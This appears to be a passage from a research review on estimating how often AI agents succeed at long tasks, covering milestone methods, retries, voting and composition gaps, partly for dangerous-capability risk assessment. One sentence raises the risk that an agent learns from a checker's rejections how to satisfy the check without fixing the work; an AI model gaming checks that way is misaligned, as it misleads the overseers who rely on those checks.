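The product of the milestone rates estimates only how often a run succeeds by passing every milestone. In the freon task, 58% of runs succeeded this way, and another 33% got the right final answer in some other way.

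Agents can bypass milestones in several ways:

- They can do the work in a different order. One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks listed signing up for an online recipe service before installing Flask, a tool for building websites, but nothing prevented an agent from installing Flask first.
- They can skip a milestone or guess its result. In one of the ten tasks, a subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier work could still guess correctly one time in 12.
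- They can use a method that the evaluators did not foresee. The evaluators expected an agent to solve one problem in kilometres per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour.
- They can do the required work and fail to report it in the right format. This is a recording error, but it lowers the estimate in the same way.

These tasks were chosen to suit the method, so each subtask depended on the result of the previous one. An open-ended task could probably be completed in more ways. For instance, a programmer debugging a large codebase can often fix the errors in many orders. Even the Bitcoin task can be done another way, since an agent that can program could generate a key and derive an address from it without downloading wallet software.

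Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing milestones carefully. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend defining each stage by a condition the result must meet, rather than by a number of actions. An agent that calculates a speed in marathons per hour then passes if the speed is correct. This does not help if the agent can complete the task without meeting the condition.

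### Why precise estimates can still be wrong

The main advantage of milestones is that they reduce variance, or how much an estimate would change if someone repeated the whole experiment. Suppose a task has three compulsory milestones, each with a 10% success rate, so the agent completes the task in 0.1% of attempts. An evaluator would usually see no successes in 100 full runs, but 100 runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone. The milestone estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for the full-run estimate. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task into compulsory milestones never increases the variance if there are as many samples at each milestone as full runs.

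Now suppose the agent also succeeds in another 0.1% of attempts by a route that skips a milestone. The true rate is 0.2%, but the milestone estimate still centres on 0.1%. This systematic error, called bias, does not shrink as the sample grows. With 10,000 runs per milestone, the 95% interval would run from about 0.09% to 0.11%, so the evaluator would be very confident in an estimate that is half the true rate.

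The usual measure of total error combines the two:

mean squared error = variance + bias².

By this measure, the biased estimate can still be better when data are scarce. In the example, the milestone estimate is typically closer to the truth until the evaluator can do about 2,000 full runs. But its interval is misleading at any sample size, because it reflects only the variance and not the bias. For a dangerous capability, an upper bound that is too low is also more harmful than one that is too high.

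Engineers have long used a similar calculation, called subset simulation, to estimate the chance that a structure fails. To find the probability that a building sways by more than 50 centimetres, they might estimate the chance that it exceeds 10, then the chance that it exceeds 20 given that it has exceeded 10, and so on, and multiply these probabilities. A building cannot reach 50 centimetres without passing 10 and 20, but an evaluator has to assume that an agent cannot complete the task without reaching each milestone.

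The engineering methods also start each stage differently. In multilevel splitting, a closely related technique, a simulation saves its complete state when it reaches a new level, and new runs continue from there. Later stages therefore start from states the simulated system reached by itself, as in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, rather than from states someone wrote by hand. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes this procedure for rare failures in communication networks.

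Researchers have recently applied such methods to rare outputs of language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version that sets the levels from the sample, discards the cases below each level and continues from copies of the rest. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly works through responses of increasing severity. Both define the rare event as a score above some threshold, so any output that qualifies must also score above every lower threshold. A score that must rise on every route to success is much harder to find for a long agent task.

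Importance sampling, another established method, resembles expert best-of-N but weights the results correctly. It samples from a distribution in which the event is more common, then multiplies each result by its original probability divided by its probability under the new distribution. It can also miss some routes to the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the new distribution gives some routes too little probability, their weights become very large and the estimate becomes unstable. If the sample includes none of those routes, the estimate will be too low.

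### The transport assumption

Even if every milestone is compulsory, the method relies on the transport assumption. Let v_k(s) be the chance that the agent passes stage k from state s. The product rule needs q_k, the average of v_k(s) over the states the agent reaches by passing the earlier stages itself. A test from one prepared state s* measures v_k(s*), and the transport assumption is that v_k(s*) = q_k. An upper bound remains valid if the measured rate is too high, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require that rate to be at least as high as the agent's chance of success after any possible history. Milestone tests cannot establish this because they never cover those histories.

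Starting the agent from a clean prepared state can make a stage easier than it is in a real run. The files are tidy, the earlier decisions are sound, and the agent has its full time allowance and no long record of false starts to read. The state may also reveal which approach works. But a prepared state can also make a stage harder if the agent has to continue an unfamiliar solution without the notes it would have made along the way.

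The program-modifying task from the ten-task experiment shows how much a stage's starting state can affect the estimate. The agent passed the first milestone in seven of 100 runs, all with poor solutions, and it almost never passed the second milestone from those solutions. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%, but one success in 100 runs is too little evidence to tell which estimate was closer.

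In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) examined the same problem in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They saved states exactly two actions from success and had different agents try to finish from identical copies. In rooms new to the agents, the weaker agent finished 7 of the 16 states it had reached itself (44%) and 58 of the 99 that a stronger agent had reached (59%). In familiar rooms, the figures were 32% and 53%. The weaker agent reached few of these states itself, and the two agents may have reached them on different tasks. Still, an evaluator who tested the weaker agent only from the stronger agent's states would probably overestimate how often it finishes from states it reaches itself.

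Software tests show larger differences. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coding agents scored above 80% when each stage began from the project's official code, but at most 38% when they built on their own work. These scores give partial credit, so an evaluator cannot multiply them as if they were success rates.

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on chains of related bugs, usually three per chain. Seven models fixed 58.9% of bugs on average when the earlier bugs had correct fixes, and 36.5% when the agents worked on top of their own earlier changes. Much of this drop is irrelevant to the product rule, because the lower figure includes bugs that came after one the agent had failed to fix. The gap was far smaller for whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when each bug started from correct code, and in 17.0% when they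 worked on top of their own changes.

For a chain of three bugs, the clean-state rate gives 0.589³, or 20%, close to the real 17%. The rate from continuous runs gives 0.365³, or 5%, which is much too low, again because early failures count twice. In this case, multiplying the rate from clean prepared states was far more accurate than multiplying the overall rate from real runs. A few combinations of model and setup completed more chains when working continuously. Jin and colleagues attribute this to correct earlier fixes that left useful context for the next bug.

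Clean states can also be incompatible. Suppose the prepared state for stage three contains a database that the reference solution created in stage two, but the agent would have solved stage two correctly without one. Its success rates at the two stages then come from work that could never occur in the same run. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to declare how they chose each starting state and what information it gives the agent, and then to compare the product of the stage success rates with the success rate in full runs. They express the difference as ln(predicted rate / observed rate). If an agent passes each of four stages 80% of the time, its predicted rate is 41%. If it succeeds in 10% of full runs, the result is 1.41, so the prediction was about four times too high. For the bug chains, the result is only 0.16.

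That comparison requires enough full successes to measure the observed rate. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tests base models, which have not yet been trained as agents and almost never complete a coding task from the start. It places them partway through a stronger model's successful run, just before the decisive step, and measures whether any of several continuations solves the task. This test can reveal differences between models that would all score zero on the full task. It cannot be used to calculate their full success rates, because these models would hardly ever reach those states on their own.

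Peng and colleagues' approximation implies that an evaluator would need about 4,000 full runs to measure a success rate of 1 in 1,000 to within roughly 50%. Evaluators can therefore check milestone estimates without a large number of runs only where success is fairly common, and they have to assume that the errors are similar where it is rare.

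## How retries, checkpoints and error correction change the estimate

The product rule assumes that an agent can't recover from an error. If the agent can notice a mistake and repeat the step, its end-to-end success rate may be far higher than the product of its single-attempt success rates. The gain depends mainly on how many of its errors the agent detects and how much work it loses when a step fails.

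### Retry arithmetic

An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes all 20 in 12% of runs. Suppose a check follows every step, and the agent retries once whenever the check finds an error. If the check finds every error, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The agent then completes 0.99^20, or 82%, of runs. If the check finds only half the errors, each step ends correctly with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 94.5%, and the agent completes 32% of runs.

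In general, if p is the success rate of one try and d is the share of errors that the check detects, one retry raises the success rate of a step to p + (1 − p) × d × p. For the 20-step task, this gives:

| Share of errors detected | Success with one retry per step | Success with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 32% | 34% |
| 90% | 68% | 80% |
| 100% | 82% | 100% |

An undetected error is a mistake that the agent does not notice and carries into later steps. More retries prevent few of these errors, because the agent stops trying as soon as the check accepts a result. With unlimited retries, the success rate of a step is the share of accepted results that are correct, p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)), where p is the chance that an attempt is correct and d is the chance that the check detects an error. If p is 90% and the check detects half the errors, the success rate is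 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for a single retry.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in programming. They ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests, and the programs written by weaker models failed more often. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

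When a check catches every error, retries add little work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected work for n steps as n(1 + c)/(1 − ε), where ε is the error rate of one try and c is the work of a check relative to a try. If checks take no work, the agent needs about 22 tries on average to complete the 20-step task without an error.

The table is based on four assumptions: every undetected error is fatal, the check never rejects correct work, the agent can undo a failed try, and each new try has the same 90% chance of success. If some undetected errors are harmless, the true success rate is higher than the table shows. If any of the other assumptions is false, the true rate is usually lower.

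Real checks do reject correct work. On retail tasks, a checker tested in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) rejected 61% of wrong outcomes and 17% of correct ones. Let f be the share of correct results that a check rejects, and suppose the agent keeps its second try without checking it again. The success rate of a step is then

p × [1 + (1 − p)(d − f)].

A retry therefore helps as long as the check rejects wrong work more often than correct work. That checker judged finished tasks, but a check with the same rejection rates after each of the 20 steps would raise end-to-end success from 12% to 29%. If the check never rejected correct work, success would reach 40%.

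False rejections can do more harm if the agent tinkers with its correct work instead of starting the step again. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, allows for this with the formula

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr,

where b is the chance that an unnecessary correction damages correct work and r is the chance that a needed correction succeeds. Dastidar measured these rates in the spreadsheet tool of his own company, Leni. After a large model had edited a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculated the formulas and a small model compared the results with the instructions. This caught about 20% of faulty spreadsheets and repaired about 75% of those, with no observed damage to correct ones. The same rates at every step would raise success on the 20-step task only from 12% to 17%. In a preliminary test, the large model compared the results itself, and the number of rescued spreadsheets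 fell from six to two. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model is a poor judge of its own mistakes.

Each retry also gives wrong work another chance to pass a check. Suppose the check accepts 10% of wrong results and the agent keeps getting a step wrong. The formula in *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives a probability of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, that the check accepts a wrong result within five tries. The risk is greater if the agent learns from the rejections how to satisfy the check without fixing the work.

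The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success is badly wrong in practice. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) reports that a coding agent called USEagent solves 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five. If each attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success on every problem, five attempts would have solved 87%. Yang attributes the shortfall to differences in difficulty between problems.

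Another agent, Verdent, raised its success rate from 76.1% with one attempt to 81.2% with three, but the rate would have reached 98.6% if the attempts were independent. Yang attributes this shortfall to failed attempts that stayed in the agent's working text and misled it. But Yang fitted this explanation to a single result, and differences in difficulty between tasks could explain that result equally well. An evaluator should therefore measure success after retries directly, using the same check that the agent will have in the full run.

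### What a failed attempt erases

When success at a task is rare and dangerous, retries raise the risk. The milestone method of Phuong and colleagues estimates the chance of success in one attempt at the whole task, but an agent may be able to keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how the risk grows with the number of attempts. In their model, the agent has B attempts to complete k milestones in a fixed order. Each attempt is at one milestone and succeeds with probability p.

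Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it has to pass all k milestones in a row. There are roughly B points at which such a streak could begin, and each has a probability of p^k. The chance of completing the task is therefore about

B × p^k.

Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. Any k successes among the B attempts are then enough. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance is about

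(Bp)^k / k!.

These approximations hold when B is large and, for full reset, B × p^k is small or, for full retention, B × p is small. With 100 attempts, four milestones and p = 0.001, the chance of completion is about 1 in 10 billion under full reset and about 4 in a million under full retention, which is roughly 40,000 times as high. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance under full reset but multiplies it by 16 under full retention.

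Checkpoints give results between those of restarting the whole task after a failure and retrying each milestone separately. If the agent saves its progress only after the second milestone, the chance in this example is about 5 in a billion. The chance is intermediate because the average number of attempts needed is also intermediate. Passing all four milestones in a row takes about a trillion attempts on average, passing them in two pairs takes about two million, and passing them one at a time takes 4,000.

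The same test record can therefore support very different conclusions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the "Implement paper" record of ten failures at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the record supports a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 185 attempts under full reset, but for only 10 attempts under full retention. If the success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, 40 failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so the record cannot rule that rate out. Under full retention, an agent with that rate has less than a 1% chance of four successes in ten attempts but more than a 1% chance in eleven, which is why the limit is 10.

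A safety assessor who wants to use such a record must first find out how much progress a failure would erase. A hacker who has stolen a password still has it if the next step fails, and so keeps almost all of their progress. If the defenders notice the failure and replace every password, the hacker is nearly back at the start.

The 1% limits also require that the agent cannot bypass a milestone and that the transport assumption holds after every possible history. Measured rates that are right only on average are not enough, as shown by a counterexample in which a hidden cause makes every attempt succeed or every attempt fail.

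Suppose 1% of networks have a flaw that lets an agent pass both milestones of an attack, and the agent fails both on all other networks. An evaluator who tests each milestone on freshly chosen networks will measure a 1% success rate at each. With two attempts and full retention, the model gives a risk of 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The true risk is 1 in 100, because an agent that passes the first milestone always passes the second. With four such milestones and four attempts, the model would give 1 in 100 million, but the true risk would still be 1 in 100.

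Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list this kind of shared cause among the limits of their result. They add that the transport assumption can fail if the agent improves from one attempt to the next, for example by taking notes on its failures. The figure of 185 also depends on a computer search that they have not formally verified. Full reset without a search gives a limit of 169, so the search makes little difference to the result.

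### Voting over steps

An agent can also correct errors without being able to check whether an answer is right, by producing several answers to the same step and keeping the most common one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this kind of voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

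The researchers split the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the language model handled one move. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system then passed the winning answer to the next call, with no other record of the earlier work. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was small even by 2025 standards.

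For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

When p is 99.9%, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong winner about 1,000 times less likely. One more vote is therefore enough to compensate for a task 1,000 times longer:

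| Steps in the task | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 million | about 0% | 37% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | about 0% | about 0% | 37% | 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. This works only if each step is small. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two calls would rarely produce exactly the same series, and the number of calls needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

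The formula also assumes that errors on the same move are independent. To make them more independent, the system discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 once an answer passed about 700 tokens. Without the discards, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Even with the discards, one move took 18 rounds to settle.

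This experiment also shows a successful prediction of whole-task performance from subtask results. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on a random sample of moves, starting from correct positions. They calculated that a lead of three would give at least a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and the full run then succeeded. One success can't confirm the 95% figure. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because a correct position contains the same information whether an evaluator prepared it or the system reached it, so the transport assumption holds almost automatically.

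Few composite tasks are like the one in this experiment. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the experiment tested only whether the system could carry out a plan it was given. The moves were also much alike and had similar error rates. Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, which high average accuracy does not guarantee.

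In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two groups of checkers along a single row. They again supplied the strategy and gave the model one move at a time. With 11 checkers a side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 a side, which takes only 168 moves, the success rate with voting was 16%. On a few moves, the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it lost one checker from a long row of identical ones.

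More votes make a step less reliable when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, the right one wins 23% of the time when voting stops at a lead of three, and 2% of the time when it stops at a lead of ten. Suppose a puzzle takes 168 moves, of which 165 have an accuracy of 99.9% and three have 40%. The average is 98.8%. If every move had that accuracy, voting with a lead of three would solve the puzzle 99.97% of the time. With the three hard moves, it would do so about 1% of the time. A random sample of moves could easily miss all three.

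Pushkin and Abbé raised success with 12 checkers a side to 56% by giving the model more context. When votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, then combined the predictions. They also found that different models tend to make errors on different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the shared errors.

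### Which tasks allow cheap checking and reversal

Formal mathematics is close to the ideal case. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the agent can discard a failed attempt without consequences. For a proof with many separate lemmas, an evaluator can reasonably use the success rate after many retries if the agent can prove every lemma at least sometimes. But the checker does not verify that the agent has stated the right theorem.

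Programming comes next. Tests run quickly and version control can restore the files, but ordinary tests can miss a lot, as Stroebl and colleagues' results show. Data analysis is harder to check, since a mistake like the bus-lane agent's zero journey times may never cause an error message. In open-ended research, checking a result can take as long as producing it, so checking after every step could make the work take twice as long or longer.

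Restoring an earlier state helps only if the agent then does something different. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the origins of errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgements. A checkpoint may also contain the error, so *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) separates saving a state from approving it for reuse.

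Actions outside the agent's own files are the hardest to reverse. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a retry could pay twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an agent that checked whether its action had taken effect before retrying duplicated far fewer actions than one that retried without checking. However, this check can't recall a payment that went to the wrong person.

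In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) examined how often errors can be repaired. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service and other software tasks. They demonstrated a repair for 57 and proved that none existed for 15, leaving 57 unresolved. Even when a repair exists, agents often miss it. In a separate analysis of 30 runs, they looked for the moment when an error became impossible to repair. They could locate it in nine runs, and in all nine it was the mistaken action itself. A check that runs after such an action is too late, so unless something checks the action beforehand, the estimate for that step should use the success rate of a single try.

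## Experiments that test the parts and the whole separately

Retries and votes help when a system sometimes gets a step wrong. A composition gap is a different kind of failure, in which a system passes every part alone but fails the whole. To look for such gaps, researchers give the same system both whole problems and their parts, then compare the results problem by problem.

### Two-hop questions

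In 2022, Press and colleagues used questions that require two facts, one of which is needed to look up the other. To name the capital of Africa's second-largest country, a model has to identify the country as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and then recall that its capital is Kinshasa. Each step, or "hop", can also be asked as a separate question. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), GPT-3-family models, now long out of date, consistently failed such questions despite answering both hops correctly. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

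Two-hop questions suit the comparison because they involve almost no work beyond the two subtasks. Once a model has the first answer, it only has to put it into the second question, so an evaluator is unlikely to have missed a subtask.

### Predicted and additional shortfalls

A system can score lower on the whole than on either part without having a composition gap, because the product rule already predicts a lower score. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions by Press and colleagues. On average, the models answered 69% of the individual hops correctly, which predicts a score of about 48% on the full questions, and they scored 52%.

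The prediction was slightly low because success on the two hops was positively correlated. An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by measuring the share of questions on which a model got both hops right. On Bamboogle that share was 53%, almost exactly the score on the full questions. Nearly all of the shortfall came from hops the models could not answer.

Researchers measure the additional shortfall in two ways, and chance affects them differently. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of two parts right on each attempt, and no difficulty combining them. It gets both parts right separately on 81% of questions, and it also gets the whole right on 81%. Alazraki and colleagues subtract one figure from the other, which correctly gives a gap of zero. Khandelwal and Pavlick take only the questions on which every part was right and report how often the whole was wrong. For this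 model that would be 19%, because it has to get both parts right again when it attempts the whole.

Both teams had the models always choose the most probable next token, which removes most of the variation between identical runs. But a model may still get a part right on its own and wrong inside a longer question, or the reverse, because the two inputs are different.

### Common sense combined with arithmetic

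Alazraki and colleagues found a much larger gap on their own benchmark. Each of its 180 test questions combines one everyday choice with one arithmetic operation. In a typical example, someone is cleaning a kitchen and a bedroom and mopping the floors "where possible". The kitchen is tiled and measures 3.5 by 4 metres, while the bedroom is carpeted and measures 4.5 by 5 metres. The task is to calculate the area they mop, which is 14 square metres because only the tiled floor can be mopped. The two parts are also tested separately, with a common-sense question about which floors can be mopped and an arithmetic question in which that choice is already made.

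| | Common-sense part | Arithmetic part | Both parts right | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 84% | 68% | 33% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning 14.7B | 96% | 95% | 92% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 96% | 90% | 73% |
| Average of 16 models | 88% | 90% | 80% | 51% |
| People | 84% | 89% | 79% | 83% |

The average model's results on the parts predict a score of about 80%, so failures on the parts don't account for the remaining 29 points. About three-quarters of the failures on combined questions came from models that had got both parts right alone. These failures make up roughly a third of all questions, which is more than 29 points because the models also answered some combined questions correctly after failing a part. Those successes offset some of the failures when the actual score is subtracted from the predicted one.

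In one failure, Llama 3.3 70B had to count the medals earned by a user of a fitness app, who gets one for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When asked only about the events, the model correctly excluded basketball, which has ten players on court. In the combined question, it awarded medals for four basketball games on the grounds that a session might include several matches, so it counted seven medals instead of three.

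The people were 45 crowd workers with at least a high-school education, working without calculators. No one answered both a combined question and one of its parts, so the 79% in the table comes from different people's answers and could understate how often one person would get both parts right. But people cannot get both parts right more often than they get the harder part right, which was 84% of the time, so the human gap is at most about two points. The larger models scored higher than the crowd workers on each part but lower on the combined questions, so comparing only the part scores would have given the wrong ranking for the combined questions.

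Alazraki and colleagues looked for several causes of the gap and found that longer questions explain some of it. When they added the irrelevant numbers back into the common-sense questions, average accuracy fell from 88% to 81%, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 81% to 63%. Distraction could therefore account for up to about seven of the 29 points on average, and considerably more in small models. Asking the models to divide each question into smaller ones still left a gap of 27 points.

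Their preferred explanation is that models have seen few questions of this mixed kind in training and treat them as pure arithmetic. On a statistical measure of how predictable a text is to a model, the combined questions were less predictable than their parts. Models also had almost no gap on MultiArith, a benchmark with two arithmetic steps per question, but their scores there were so close to 100% that any gap would have been small.

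The evidence from inside the models is weaker. In two models, the neurons most relevant to the combined questions overlapped substantially with those for the arithmetic questions (39% and 54%) and very little with those for the common-sense questions (3% and 10%). However, some of the overlap may reflect only a shared answer, because the method identifies neurons that contribute to the correct answer, and the combined question has the same answer as the arithmetic one. In the mopping example, both answers are 14, while the common-sense answer is "the kitchen".

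A simpler possibility is also that the hard part is noticing that there is a choice to make. The evaluators did this for the model when they wrote the separate question, "Which floors can be mopped?", but with the combined question the model has to do it itself.

### Larger models and written reasoning

Khandelwal and Pavlick extended the two-hop test to newer models and 18 kinds of task, such as giving the birth year of a book's author or translating the opposite of a word into Spanish. Most of the models had to answer immediately, without writing out the intermediate result. On four of the tasks, with 100 examples each, they measured how often a model failed the whole after getting every hop right:

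| Model | Failed the whole after passing every hop |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons in writing first) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasons in writing first) | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but with diminishing returns. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions showed no improvement over the 70-billion-parameter version. Reasoning in writing seems to help more, perhaps because a model that has written down the author's name then only has to answer an ordinary one-hop question. o4-mini probably differs from GPT-4o in other ways too, so its lower figure can't be attributed to written reasoning alone. All the models wrote out their steps on Alazraki and colleagues'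 mixed questions, and those trained specifically to reason had gaps as large as the rest.

In the same study, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to examine how models reach correct answers. This technique maps a model's internal state at each layer to the words it most resembles. When Llama 3 (3B) translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite became readable in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became readable, even when the year was right, so the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year.

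The model's route was only weakly related to its accuracy on a task. It depended more on how the model represents words as points in space. Where one fixed shift in that space led from most of a task's inputs to their final answers, the model tended to skip the intermediate result. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in how readable the intermediate results were. The logit lens can miss information stored in another form, so an intermediate result that it couldn't read may still have been present. But if models do sometimes skip the intermediate result, tests of the separate hops measure steps that the models don't take in those cases. Such a model could correctly give the birth year of a film's director but fail when asked who directed the film.

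### Supplying the plan and the intermediate answers

A model that fails a whole problem may have lacked a plan, got a step wrong or been unable to put the results together. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tried to separate these causes with a test called OracleLadder. GPT-5.4 divided each of 354 mathematics problems into milestones, and a program graded all the answers. Each tested model then attempted:

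1. every milestone alone, except the final one, which combines the results
2. the whole problem with no help
3. the whole problem with a roadmap that described the milestones
4. the whole problem with the roadmap and the correct answers to those milestones.

Each model had eight attempts at each test and passed if at least one was correct. Wang and colleagues recorded a composition gap when a model passed all the tested milestones but failed the whole problem at every level of help. This definition is stricter than the usual one because the model must fail even when given the intermediate answers.

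| | Passed every tested milestone | Solved the whole, no help | Solved the whole at some level of help | Composition gap | Gap without suspected grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base model) | 86% | 21% | 43% | 48% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86% | 45% | 60% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 15% | 36% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 40% | 52% | 35% | 25% |

Two more versions of Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning, fell within the same ranges. The composition gap was therefore 33–48% of problems, or 24–37% once suspected grading errors were removed. These models were released in 2024 and 2025, or built on one that was, so the figures may not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

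The roadmaps did give the models useful information. One of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B solved 96 problems with no help, 123 with the roadmap and 140 with the answers as well. A roadmap for a different problem lowered the number to 78, and general advice to work in steps left it at 96.

Wang and colleagues kept a problem only if the base version of Qwen3-8B failed the whole problem in all eight attempts but solved every tested milestone at least once. Because of this selection, the 33–48% does not estimate how often models fail this way in mathematics. The selection also favours problems with a faulty answer key. If the official answer to the whole problem is wrong, every model that solves it correctly will be marked wrong, but may still pass the milestones.

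The pass mark of one success in eight makes gaps more likely too. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of two milestones in one attempt. It will pass both milestone tests 69% of the time. If it needs both results to solve the whole problem, it will succeed in only 4% of attempts and fail all eight 72% of the time, even if combining the results is trivial. OracleLadder largely rules out this explanation by supplying the answers, which is its main advantage over a simple comparison of parts and whole.

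Wang and colleagues couldn't test the final step alone because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model that "passes every part" has therefore passed every part except the last, and it may fail the whole problem because it can't do that step.

Two of the researchers read 100 problems that one of the trained models had failed at every level. They judged that the roadmap had left out a necessary step in 50, the answer key or grading was at fault in 26, and the model had really failed to combine the results in 18. The other six were too hard or had an unclear milestone. If the 100 were typical, the model really failed to combine results on about 10% of all 354 problems, compared with a measured composition gap of 47%. The 10% could be too low, because a fixed rule settled disagreements between the two readers in favour of the other explanations.

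The figure could also be too high. When the researchers ran the same model again on those 18 problems, it solved 11 at least once. That model later became unavailable, so they gave the problems, with roadmaps and answers, to the standard version of Qwen3-8B and graded its work by hand. It solved 16 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the 18 problems had faulty official answers.

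In the one clear case that survived, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones of an area problem in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts when given both answers. gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts from the same information. The failure is therefore real, but the headline figures greatly overstate how often the experiment caught it. Removing suspected grading errors, which gives the 24–37%, corrects only part of this overstatement. The AI model's flags for those errors poorly matched the human readers' judgments of which problems were affected, and removing the errors does not correct for incomplete roadmaps.

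The size of the gap also depends on how finely someone divides the problem. Wang and colleagues had another model, Inkling, write new roadmaps for 39 of the problems, with about seven tested milestones each instead of two. gpt-oss-20b had passed every tested milestone on 35 of these problems under the old roadmaps, but did so on only two under the new ones. As a result, 11 problems moved from "composition gap" to "capability gap", the label for problems on which a model fails a milestone and also fails the whole at every level of help. The model had failed the whole of these 11 problems at every level under both sets of roadmaps.

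For the same reason, the gap almost vanished on 73 problems from two other mathematics collections. The roadmaps there were longer, and Qwen3-8B passed every tested milestone on only one problem, so only that problem could show a composition gap.

A small programming trial gives better evidence of a model combining parts successfully. On ten problems, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41% with a plan and 89% with working versions of the functions it needed. With those functions it solved all ten problems at least once. Before the trial, a program had confirmed that the functions were enough to build a working solution. The mathematics roadmaps had no such guarantee, and half of those audited were incomplete.

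### Unused ability or missing skill

A model may also do a subtask less thoroughly when that subtask is part of a larger task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated world of blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. In one task, a model got three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%.

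If two blocks are really 8 and 7.5 centimetres tall, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 32% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces that to about 9%.

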